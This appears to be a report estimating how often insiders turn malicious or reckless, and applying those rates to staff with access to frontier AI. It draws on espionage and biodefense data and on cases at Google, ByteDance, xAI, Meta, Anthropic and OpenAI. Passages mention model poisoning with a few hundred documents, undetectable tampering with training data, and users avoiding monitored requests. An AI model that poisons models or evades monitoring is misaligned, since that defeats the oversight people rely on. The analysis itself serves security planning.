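| When they began spying | Spies with clearances | People with clearances at any one time | Spies per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 3–5 million (assumed) | 0.3–0.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 3.2–4.2 million | 1.2–1.6 |
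| 1990–2015 | 37 | 3.2–5.1 million | 0.3–0.4 |
| Whole period | 138 | 3–5 million | 0.4–0.7 |

Over the whole period, there was about one known spy for every two million person-years. The rate would be higher if it covered only people who had access to secrets. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counted 4.24 million people eligible for access in October 2019, of whom 2.95 million had it. Using the smaller number would raise the 2019 rate by about 44 percent.

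The espionage rate in the 1980s was about four times as high as in the following decades. Herbig attributes much of the increase to young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. The authorities intercepted 39 percent of that decade's spies before they had passed anything on. A rate can therefore change fourfold within a generation, even in the same country under broadly the same clearance system.

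The later fall may be smaller than it appears, because some people who began spying shortly before 2015 had not been caught by then. If every spy took six years to identify, the survey would have found only those who began in the first 20 of the 26 years from 1990 to 2015. The true rate would then be 30 percent higher, but still well below the rate for the 1980s.

### Four spies at wartime Los Alamos

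Four known spies worked at Los Alamos during the war, when its staff accumulated roughly 2,000 to 4,000 person-years. That is one spy for every 500 to 1,000 person-years, or 1,000 to 2,000 per million. The 95 percent interval for a count of four runs from 1.1 to 10.2. Including the uncertainty in person-years widens the range to about 270 to 5,100 per million.

This rate includes everyone who spied while working at Los Alamos. Fuchs was already a spy when he arrived, so a rate for people who *became* spies there would include three at most. The rate may have been higher among scientists with broad access, a group that included Fuchs and Hall. The size of that group is uncertain, but if it made up a fifth of the staff, its rate would be 2,500 to 5,000 per million.

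### Why the rates are so different

| Population and act | Events | Person-years | Rate per million | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biodefense, attack with a pathogen | 1 | About 250,000 | 4 | 0.1–22 |
| Americans with clearances, espionage | 138 | 207–345 million | 0.4–0.7 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Wartime Los Alamos, espionage | 4 | 2,000–4,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 270–5,100 |

The espionage rate at wartime Los Alamos was 250 to 500 times the attack rate in biodefense, and well over a thousand times the espionage rate among Americans with clearances. Both gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The intervals for biodefense and for people with clearances overlap, so the figures do not show that a scientist who works with pathogens is more likely to attack than an ordinary official with a clearance is to spy.

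One reason for the high rate at Los Alamos is the value of its secrets. The atomic bomb was probably the most valuable secret of the war, whereas most people with clearances have nothing that a foreign government would pay much for. The value of secrets also seems to matter among people with clearances. About a third of them held a Top Secret clearance in 2019, whereas 95 of the 138 spies in Herbig's survey had one. If the proportion was similar in earlier decades, someone with a Top Secret clearance was more than four times as likely to be a known spy as someone with a lower one. This difference is still far smaller than the gap between Los Alamos and everyone else.

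Soviet intelligence was also looking for people inside the bomb project. Among Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979, roughly half were recruits rather than volunteers, and foreign intelligence services had recruited 79 percent of those recruits. The Soviet Union and its allies were the recipients in 83 percent of attempted or completed deliveries by Americans who began spying in that period, but in only 13 percent of those by people who began after 1990.

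Ideology made it easier to recruit the four Los Alamos spies. The Soviet Union was an American ally until 1945, and all four were communists or sympathised with communism. Later spies had more varied motives. The count that found only one American spying solely for money after 1990 left out everyone with mixed motives. In Herbig's later survey, money was the most common motive in that period, at 28 percent, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent.

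Los Alamos also hired quickly and had little time to vet people. An employer with more time might have turned away some of the spies, though probably not Hall, who was a teenager.

Finally, the Los Alamos spies may have been easier to count because American codebreakers read Soviet cables about them. Few employers see an enemy's records of its agents. If investigators had found only one in ten of the spies among Americans with clearances, the true rate would be about 5 per million, still at least 200 times lower than at wartime Los Alamos.

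Los Alamos had all of these conditions at the same time, so there is no way to tell how much each one contributed. An employer that has valuable secrets but hires slowly therefore cannot simply lower the Los Alamos rate to estimate its own.

### Insiders nobody found

All these estimates are based on known cases. Herbig has no doubt that there were other American spies whom the authorities never found or never made public. At Los Alamos, the public knew of three wartime spies until 2019, when the exposure of a fourth, Seborer, raised the rate by a third more than 70 years after the events.

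The size of the error depends on the act. An anthrax attack is hard to miss because people fall ill, but the theft of a little anthrax that is never used could easily go unnoticed. The estimate of 4 per million may therefore be reasonable for attacks, but it is of little use for estimating theft.

Organisations also keep some incidents to themselves. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents through international bodies, but have no comparable system for security incidents. As a result, managers at other plants and anyone compiling statistics may never hear about a thief at one plant.

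Counting undetected cases could only raise the estimated rate of espionage among people with clearances. For the true rate to be 10 per million rather than 0.5, investigators would have to have missed 95 percent of all spies. That is conceivable for minor cases but harder to believe of spies who supplied important secrets for years, because defectors and captured records have exposed many of them.

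### Choosing a field because something went wrong

People study insiders in biodefense largely because of the anthrax letters. When a field is chosen because an attack happened there, the rate calculated from it will usually be too high. Suppose 20 fields each have 250,000 person-years and a true rate of 0.2 attacks per million person-years. We would expect one attack across all 20 fields. If it happens, researchers will probably study the field where it happened and calculate a rate of 4 per million, which is 20 times too high.

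The error gets worse as the group gets smaller. The FBI ruled out as many as 419 people other than Ivins who might have had access to the spores at some time in the four years before the attack. Even if all of them had access throughout, the total would be fewer than 1,700 person-years. One attack in that group would be a rate of about 600 per million person-years, 150 times the estimate for biodefense as a whole. The arithmetic is correct, but it defines the group by using the attack itself.

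The wartime figure for Los Alamos has a similar problem. If the laboratory employed an average of 5,000 people over the 70 years after the war and had another four spies in that time, the total including the war years would be eight spies in about 353,000 person-years, or 23 per million. This rate is less than a fortieth of the wartime one. The wartime figure may still be the better guide to a new, secret project that hires quickly while a hostile state tries to infiltrate it, but it is a poor guide to an established laboratory.

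### Counting unlike acts together

A count can also mix acts that have little in common. Herbig's survey includes traditional spies, but also people who leaked secrets to journalists, broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents. John Reece Roth was a retired physics professor who let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on restricted drone research. The survey counts him as one case, the same as someone who sold the names of CIA officers to Russia.

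Some of the 209 never dealt with a foreign government. For example, the FBI, posing as a Russian named Vladimir, wrote to Robert Hoffman, who had recently retired from the US Navy. Hoffman agreed to help within hours and later left submarine secrets at the foot of a tree. He clearly meant to betray his country, but nobody knows whether a real Russian would have contacted him.

Prosecutors' choices affect the numbers too. Acting as an unregistered agent is easier to prove than espionage, and since 2001 prosecutors have charged twice as many people with this offence as in any earlier decade. Some of that increase may reflect a change in legal tactics rather than in behaviour.

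In biodefense, a single doubtful case can double the estimated rate. If the contractor at Fort Detrick did puncture a colleague's protective equipment in 2025, there have been two deliberate attacks using dangerous pathogens in about 259,000 person-years, or 8 per million. But the anthrax letters killed five people, and the contractor seems to have targeted only one. The rate of 8 per million would therefore cover any attempt to infect someone, and would be too high as an estimate of attempts at mass harm.

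Insiders' jobs also vary. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This suggests that guards may be a particular risk, but assessing that risk requires knowing what share of the people with access were guards. If that share was also 41 percent, guards were no more likely to steal than anyone else.

### Reckless insiders

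The available data do not support a useful estimate of how often reckless insiders appear. Three figures that might seem to provide one differ by a factor of about 10,000.

| Possible measure of recklessness | Calculation | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| People removed from nuclear duties in the mid-1970s | 5,000 of 120,000 a year | About 42,000 |
| Matters the select agent program referred to the FBI in 2024 | 14 among 8,902 people | About 1,600 |
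| Thomas Butler's illegal shipment of plague bacteria | 1 in 250,000 person-years | 4 |

The highest figure mostly measures unfitness for the job, whether or not anyone had put anything at risk. The middle figure counts matters for possible investigation, and the FBI may have found nothing wrong in many of them. The program also refers every loss of a select agent to the FBI, according to the official report quoted by Judicial Watch. There were nine losses in 2024, so routine record-keeping errors may account for most of the 14. The lowest figure includes only Butler. Investigators examined his shipment because he had reported vials missing, and most people who break shipping rules never attract that much attention.

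Incident reports are no more helpful. According to HHS, the government received 83 reports of theft, loss or release of select agents between February 2003 and December 2006. That is about 21 a year, compared with 282 in 2024. Recklessness among laboratory workers is very unlikely to have risen 13-fold, so a more plausible explanation is that more organisations now report incidents, including hospitals that handle a select agent without realising it.

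A better estimate would require investigators to record whether the person involved in each incident knew about the risk. The Federal Select Agent Program sorts incidents into thefts, losses and releases, but these categories don't separate recklessness from accidents. Reckless acts are almost certainly much more common than attacks. The cheating at Malmstrom alone involved dozens of people, and nobody knows how many other bases and laboratories had similar undetected problems.

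## Insider incidents at AI companies

No one at an AI company is publicly known to have used an internal model to attempt mass harm. The known insiders copied trade secrets, disrupted colleagues' research, changed a chatbot's instructions without approval, or shared information they had agreed to keep private. Only one of the cases below led to a criminal conviction, and several rest on a single company's account.

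### Linwei Ding

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he had authorised access to confidential details of the chips and the systems connecting them. The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleged that he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022 and continued for almost a year. In about June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, and he pitched it to investors in Beijing that November without having told Google about it or the start-up.

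Google had more security than most of the laboratories in earlier cases. According to the indictment, it logged file transfers, compared the places where employees used their badges with the places where they logged in, and limited the network access of staff who travelled to China. Ding got around some of this with help from a colleague. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge to make it look as though he was at the office, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

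Google first noticed a problem when Ding uploaded more files on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. On December 8 he signed an affidavit stating that he had destroyed all his copies. Google apparently did not check his earlier activity until after December 29, when it learned about his Beijing pitch (through a tip, according to The Wire China). It then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023 in its logs. The detection lag was about 19 months, even though Google's systems had recorded the evidence.

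Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on December 26, so he must have done this after signing the affidavit in which he swore that he had deleted everything. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and the FBI carried out its first search the day before.

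Ding first faced four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 a second indictment raised that number to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, after hearing that he had taken more than 2,000 pages. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

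Less than seven months after that conviction, on August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China match international computing power. But Ding applied in late 2023, and the judge was concerned with Ding's intent between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the files.

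The seven trade secret convictions stood. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On September 1, he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

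Ding has an appeal pending, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) counted five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The sanctions are a government decision and do not restore the espionage convictions. On the present record, Ding is a malicious insider who stole for his own business, and a count of proven spies at AI companies should exclude him.

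### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. It later named him as Tian Keyu and alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August, so it took at most about two months to detect the tampering. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

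Rumours on Chinese social media had put the losses far higher and claimed he had disrupted thousands of chips. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It had an interest in playing down the damage, but its lawsuit gave it some reason not to understate the cost.

If the allegations against the ByteDance intern are true, this is the clearest case of sabotage inside an AI developer, and his motive resembles those of the angry workers who may have damaged nuclear plants. He had enough access to ruin other people's experiments. ByteDance did not accuse him of planting a hidden flaw in a model that customers would use. That would have been much more dangerous, and probably harder to find than failed training runs, which waste money but attract attention.

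### xAI's two kinds of insider

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed employees for unauthorised changes to the instructions that guide its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found that Grok had been told to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval.

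The second change was more conspicuous. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions on the morning of May 14, bypassing its review process and violating its policies. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain the motive, so outsiders cannot tell whether the insider was malicious or reckless.

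Users noticed the change within hours because the result was so clumsy. A subtler change might have lasted much longer. Publishing the instructions helps because outsiders can read them, but nobody can check a model's weights in the same way. An insider who altered the training data would leave no such text in the finished model.

xAI's other case is an alleged theft. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped to develop Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint alleged that he copied confidential files on July 25, three days before he resigned, and that xAI discovered this on August 11 while reviewing its security logs. The detection lag was therefore 17 days. xAI also alleged that Li admitted the copying in writing. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or other competitors.

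According to the complaint, Li had recently sold about $7 million of xAI stock, so debt checks would probably not have flagged him. Like Ding, he was allegedly preparing to leave for a competing business, but changing employers is too common in this industry to be a useful warning sign.

### Weights that recipients leaked

None of these employees is publicly known to have taken a model's weights. The known leaks came from people outside the developer who had received the weights legitimately.

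In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its language model. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta did not publicly identify the source. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in the same way. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

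The leakers probably count as reckless insiders, since they had authorised access and there is no evidence that they wanted to hurt anyone. Neither model was especially dangerous, and Meta itself released the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months later. But the LLaMA leak shows how little time a developer may have. Screening Meta's staff might not have prevented it, because the person responsible may never have worked there.

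### The contractor and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It restricted access to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. A handful of unauthorised people in a private online chat reportedly began using the model the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company.

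ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) dates the first use to April 7. Bloomberg published its report on April 21, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration, when the group still had access. If Anthropic had not noticed earlier, it took 14 days to detect the access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor and that it had found no breach beyond the vendor's systems.

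The group apparently used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites (The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). ETV Bharat adds that the members avoided cybersecurity work because they thought it might get them caught. If so, fear of monitoring limited what they did with the model, but they could keep using it for two weeks with requests that looked ordinary. A source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, but the company has not confirmed this.

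This is the only public case in which someone with authorised access allegedly helped others to use a restricted frontier model. The contractor seems to have been reckless rather than malicious. The case also shows that counting only a developer's employees can miss many people with access. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

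### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It described a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the information was, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the researchers allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. All three worked on OpenAI's safety team, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

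It is unclear whether these researchers were insiders in the sense used here, because nobody has shown that they caused harm. The BBC reported that OpenAI did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*. An employee can still break a confidentiality rule because of a safety concern. OpenAI had itself let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, spend six days in its offices investigating an attack by its AI agents. So OpenAI cannot object to all sharing with such groups, and its objection must depend on what the three shared and whether anyone had approved it.

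In a similar, earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had asked three outside researchers to comment on a safety document after removing anything sensitive. Companies are entitled to protect their secrets, including from well-meaning staff. But if a company treats a safety researcher's disclosure and a theft for a competitor as the same kind of offence, its incident count will be a poor measure of danger. Treating them alike may also discourage people from reporting problems, as Thomas Butler's prosecution may have done among scientists.

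### How the cases came to light

| Case | Class | Detection lag | Who or what revealed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Reckless use | About a week at most | Public posting | Nobody publicly identified |
| Mistral leak, 2024 | Reckless use | Unknown | Public posting | Mistral acknowledged the leak |
| Tian Keyu, ByteDance (alleged) | Sabotage | Up to 2 months | The company | Dismissal and lawsuit |
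| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft | 19 months | A tip | Prison sentence of just under a year; appealing |
| Changes to Grok, xAI (company's account) | Unauthorised change | Hours in the May case | Users | Changes reversed |
| Xuechen Li, xAI (alleged) | Theft | 17 days | The company's log review | Lawsuit and temporary work ban |
| Contractor, Anthropic (alleged) | Reckless use | 14 days | Journalists | Investigation |
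| Three researchers, OpenAI (alleged) | Reckless use at most | Unknown | The company | Dismissal |

These detection lags are far shorter than the median of about six years in the laboratory and nuclear cases. Part of the difference is probably real, because computers record what people copy, and some of these insiders published what they took or changed a product that millions of people were using. If xAI's complaint is accurate, its log review is also an example of routine monitoring that worked.

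But the comparison makes the AI companies look better than it should, because the industry is so young. As with the most recent American spies, investigators may not have caught some of its insiders yet. A similar table drawn up at Los Alamos in 1946 would not have included Klaus Fuchs or the other three known spies. The table may therefore list the careless and conspicuous insiders but omit the patient ones.

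Outsiders revealed five of the eight cases. Nobody has proved that any of the insiders worked for a foreign government, although Jason Ross Arnold fears that kind of insider most.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security against theft, each defined by the strongest attackers that a company at that level could probably stop. Insiders first appear at level 3, alongside organised cybercriminals. A company at level 2 can probably stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, but should not expect to stop a determined employee.

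Levels 4 and 5 concern operations by the most capable states. A disgruntled engineer acting alone is a level 3 problem, but is much harder to defend against when backed by a foreign intelligence service's money, training and tools. RAND's advice included keeping copies of the weights in few places, giving fewer people access to them, and running an insider threat program.

The levels measure protection against theft of weights, not how well a company could stop an authorised employee from asking an unrestricted model for help with an attack. In principle, a company could reach level 5 without preventing this.

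### What developers promise

Anthropic's safety policy has been unusually explicit about which insiders it covers. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The policy then in force listed employees among the attackers the protections were meant to stop, along with criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but it excluded "sophisticated" insiders and insiders working for a state.

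About a week before the release, Anthropic had revised the policy to define a sophisticated insider as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard just before it had to meet it. The exclusion is large. In the earlier museum example, it would be like promising to protect against theft only by employees who have no key to the storeroom.

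The measures Anthropic announced were better than that promise suggests. They included a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Both make theft harder for insiders as well as outsiders. The two-person rule is directly equivalent to the one in the nuclear forces and has the same weakness against conspirators. Anthropic was also more candid than a company that only claims to take insider threats seriously, because it let readers see exactly what it was not claiming.

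Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended a minimum roughly equivalent to level 2 for models that could significantly help someone cause mass casualties with a biological or similar weapon, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. By RAND's definitions, level 2 is not enough to stop insiders such as Ding. The company may do more in practice, and Google already had several controls against insiders when Ding worked there.

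In its statement about the researchers it dismissed, OpenAI stressed trust, saying that its safety teams need access to sensitive internal findings and could not work together without it. The same is true of most research, and wartime Los Alamos made the same argument for its weekly colloquium. This access also means that the people a company relies on to find dangerous abilities in its models are among those who could most easily misuse those abilities.

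### Outside assessments

Outside experts generally think the companies' security falls short of what their models require. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that voluntary arrangements would probably leave security uneven across AI companies, because competition discourages spending on it. They thought a government regime with inspections and penalties would achieve the most security but also burden the industry most.

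One of the milder proposals is to give AI developers more access to the government's personnel vetting programs. That could reveal a criminal record or false identity that a private employer would miss. It would be less useful against people like Ding, who prosecutors say began stealing three years after he was hired, or against a contractor's employee whom the developer never vetted.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are more concerned about secret tampering with models than about theft. They list insiders among the four main threats, alongside states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. They argue that companies have paid some attention to keeping weights secret, without fully implementing RAND's advice, but far less to protecting models from tampering. They want strict access controls, insider threat programs, and logs that nobody can alter.

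Insider sabotage of AI models is a plausible concern because a saboteur may not need to change much. In Anthropic research, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in models of very different sizes. One real-world example, though, involved an outsider who put text in public places where a developer would collect it. The public record contains no confirmed case of an employee planting such a flaw, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has, since the flaw would be designed to stay hidden.

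In the most recent test, in October 2026, outside researchers at a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a brief summary that relies on one source. Anthropic reportedly said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral told it, and that the researchers had not reached source code or model weights. They did reach some staff messages and details of pay and job offers. Such information could help a foreign intelligence service choose which employees to approach.

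## What the rates imply for staff with access to research-grade AI

Suppose an AI company gives 2,000 people access to research-grade AI for two years and replaces anyone who leaves. Together they accumulate 4,000 person-years. If insiders appear independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−rate × people × years).

The table applies this formula to three rates based on the laboratory and espionage cases.

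| Rate per million person-years | Basis | Expected number of insiders | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known espionage by Americans with clearances, roughly doubled to allow for undetected spies | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 4 | Attacks with pathogens in American biodefense | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 400 | Espionage at wartime Los Alamos, reduced | 1.6 | 80% |

The rate of 400 per million is for espionage. The four known spies at Los Alamos passed on information and attacked nobody, so an 80 percent chance of a spy is no reason to expect a murderer. The wartime estimate was 1,000 to 2,000 per million, which would mean four to eight spies in this example. A lower rate seems reasonable because the wartime spies were communist sympathisers who helped the Soviet Union, and no comparable movement links today's AI staff to a foreign state. How much lower it should be is a matter of judgement.

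These results are as uncertain as the rates behind them. The range for biodefense attacks was 0.1 to 22 per million, which puts the chance of an attacker between 0.04 and 8 percent. The espionage result depends even more on the choice of reference class. The company probably has no spy if its AI staff resemble ordinary clearance holders, but it should assume that it already employs one if they resemble the staff of the wartime bomb project.

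### How many people have access

The largest AI developers employ more than 2,000 people. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff on September 30, 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing the company's IPO filing. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that 56 percent of Anthropic's staff are technical, which would be about 3,000 people. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. That figure comes from two unnamed *Financial Times* sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

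| People with access for two years | At 1 per million | At 4 per million | At 400 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 80% |
| 3,000 (Anthropic's technical staff) | 0.6% | 2.4% | 91% |
| 5,300 (all Anthropic staff) | 1.1% | 4.2% | 99% |
| 8,000 (OpenAI's planned staff) | 1.6% | 6.2% | Over 99% |

Few companies would let all their staff use a model without safeguards, so the larger headcounts are upper limits on the number of people with that kind of access. Restricting access from 5,300 people to 500 would reduce the expected number of insiders by about 90 percent at any of the three rates. At 400 per million, however, there would still be a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 500 was a spy.

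Staff headcounts also leave out people at other companies who have access. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that a contractor allegedly helped outsiders to use. If 5,000 people at such organisations had access alongside 2,000 staff, the chance of an attacker in two years would rise from 1.6 to 5.4 percent, at a rate of 4 per million.

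A company can't take much reassurance from having seen no attempt at mass harm by its staff, because its record is too short to rule out a high rate. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, and about 2,300 a year later, according to Observer. Its staff therefore worked at most about 4,500 person-years between the end of 2024 and September 2026. With no known attempt in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 670 attempts per million person-years, well over a hundred times the biodefense estimate.

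### From one insider to many deaths

An insider who wants to kill many people may fail, and even a successful attack may kill few people. The expected harm is the chance that such an insider appears, multiplied by the chance of success and by the average number of deaths from a successful attack.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the policy institute GovAI estimated probabilities for the later steps of one type of attack, in which individuals or very small groups try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He assumed that about 1 percent of people with a science or engineering degree could make such a virus without AI. He then supposed that a future model raised this share to 11 percent and also helped with planning. In both cases, he put the chance that an attack would start an epidemic at about 20 percent.

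Applied to the 2,000 staff, these figures give about a 0.035 percent chance of disaster over two years, or one in 2,900. This is the 1.6 percent chance of an attacker multiplied by 11 percent and then by 20 percent. Without the model's help, the chance would be about 0.003 percent. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The expected number of deaths with the model's help is therefore nearly 900, though by far the most likely number is zero.

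That estimate is probably too high. It leaves out the chance that the authorities would stop the attacker, and the rate of 4 per million covers any attack with a pathogen, including attacks far less ambitious than starting an epidemic. Righetti estimates that, with AI help, only about 0.06 per million of the science graduates able to make a virus would try to do so in a given year. At that rate, the expected number of deaths falls from nearly 900 to about 13. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work reached similar but somewhat lower central estimates of the overall risk, and all were very uncertain.

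Righetti's estimates also suggest that leaked weights could add more risk than misuse by staff. He estimates that if a dangerous AI model were available to everyone, without further precautions, about 981,000 people could make such a virus and avoid being stopped. If 11 percent of 2,000 employees could do the same, that would be 220 people. Unless AI staff are thousands of times more likely than other people to attempt an attack, the AI model would add far more of this risk if its weights became public than if it stayed inside the company. A spy who gave the weights to a government would add less risk than a public leak, because governments have reasons to keep such a model to themselves.

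### What a model adds to an insider

A model could also make an insider more capable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes tests of the model, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding about uplift makes stolen weights more worrying, because a foreign intelligence service is well resourced, but it is less relevant to a lone employee who queries the model.

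Experimental evidence about inexperienced people is more reassuring. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices biology laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the people with AI and 7 percent of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

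The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. It also tested novices, whereas some insiders would be experts. Righetti assumes that the AI help in his scenario would raise the share of biologists with laboratory doctorates who could make a virus from 20 to 40 percent. He assumes a proportionally much larger increase for science graduates, but most of them would still fail.

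AI employees do not clearly belong to either group. Many know little about laboratory work but are unusually good at getting useful answers from a model. They may also have access to models that the trial's participants did not have. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on models used inside AI companies, lists models without safeguards and models that developers have deliberately trained on dangerous material to find out how much harm a model could help someone do. A biologist hired to test these models would have both the laboratory skills and the access.

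Models may help more with a cyberattack, which needs no laboratory or materials. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests run without the usual public safeguards. The company believes those safeguards would have blocked this. An employee who can run models without those safeguards therefore has a capability that the company withholds from its customers, and may not need to know how to hack.

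### Reasons to expect a higher rate

The analogy with laboratories may understate the risk of theft, because stolen model weights are closer to a finished product than stolen warhead secrets are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies' protection at roughly RAND's security level 3, which is too low to stop insiders working for a state.

Even that rating may be generous. The same article says that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview and, later that month, source code for one of its products. Neither exposure required a malicious insider, but both suggest that a determined one might have found other weaknesses.

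AI companies also vet people less thoroughly than nuclear laboratories do, and they are hiring quickly. Anthropic's staff more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, so most of its employees had worked there for less than nine months. The working population of wartime Los Alamos doubled at about the same speed. When an organisation grows this fast, managers and colleagues have little time to learn how a new employee normally behaves, which weakens any system that relies on them to notice a change.

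Foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in these companies. Anthropic warned investors that people might use false identities to get jobs there and that outsiders might pressure employees to hand over data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone has tried. Anthropic had earlier decided to search its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. That decision is somewhat better evidence, because the company took the threat seriously enough to spend money on it.

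Disagreement about AI could be another motive. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that people within the company had raised concerns about catastrophic risks. A worried researcher might leak secrets, as Theodore Hall did, or sabotage a training run, but would be unlikely to commit mass murder, since the fear is that AI will cause a catastrophe. AI staff also have more lawful ways to object than Hall did. They can resign, speak publicly or campaign for regulation.

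### Reasons to expect a lower rate

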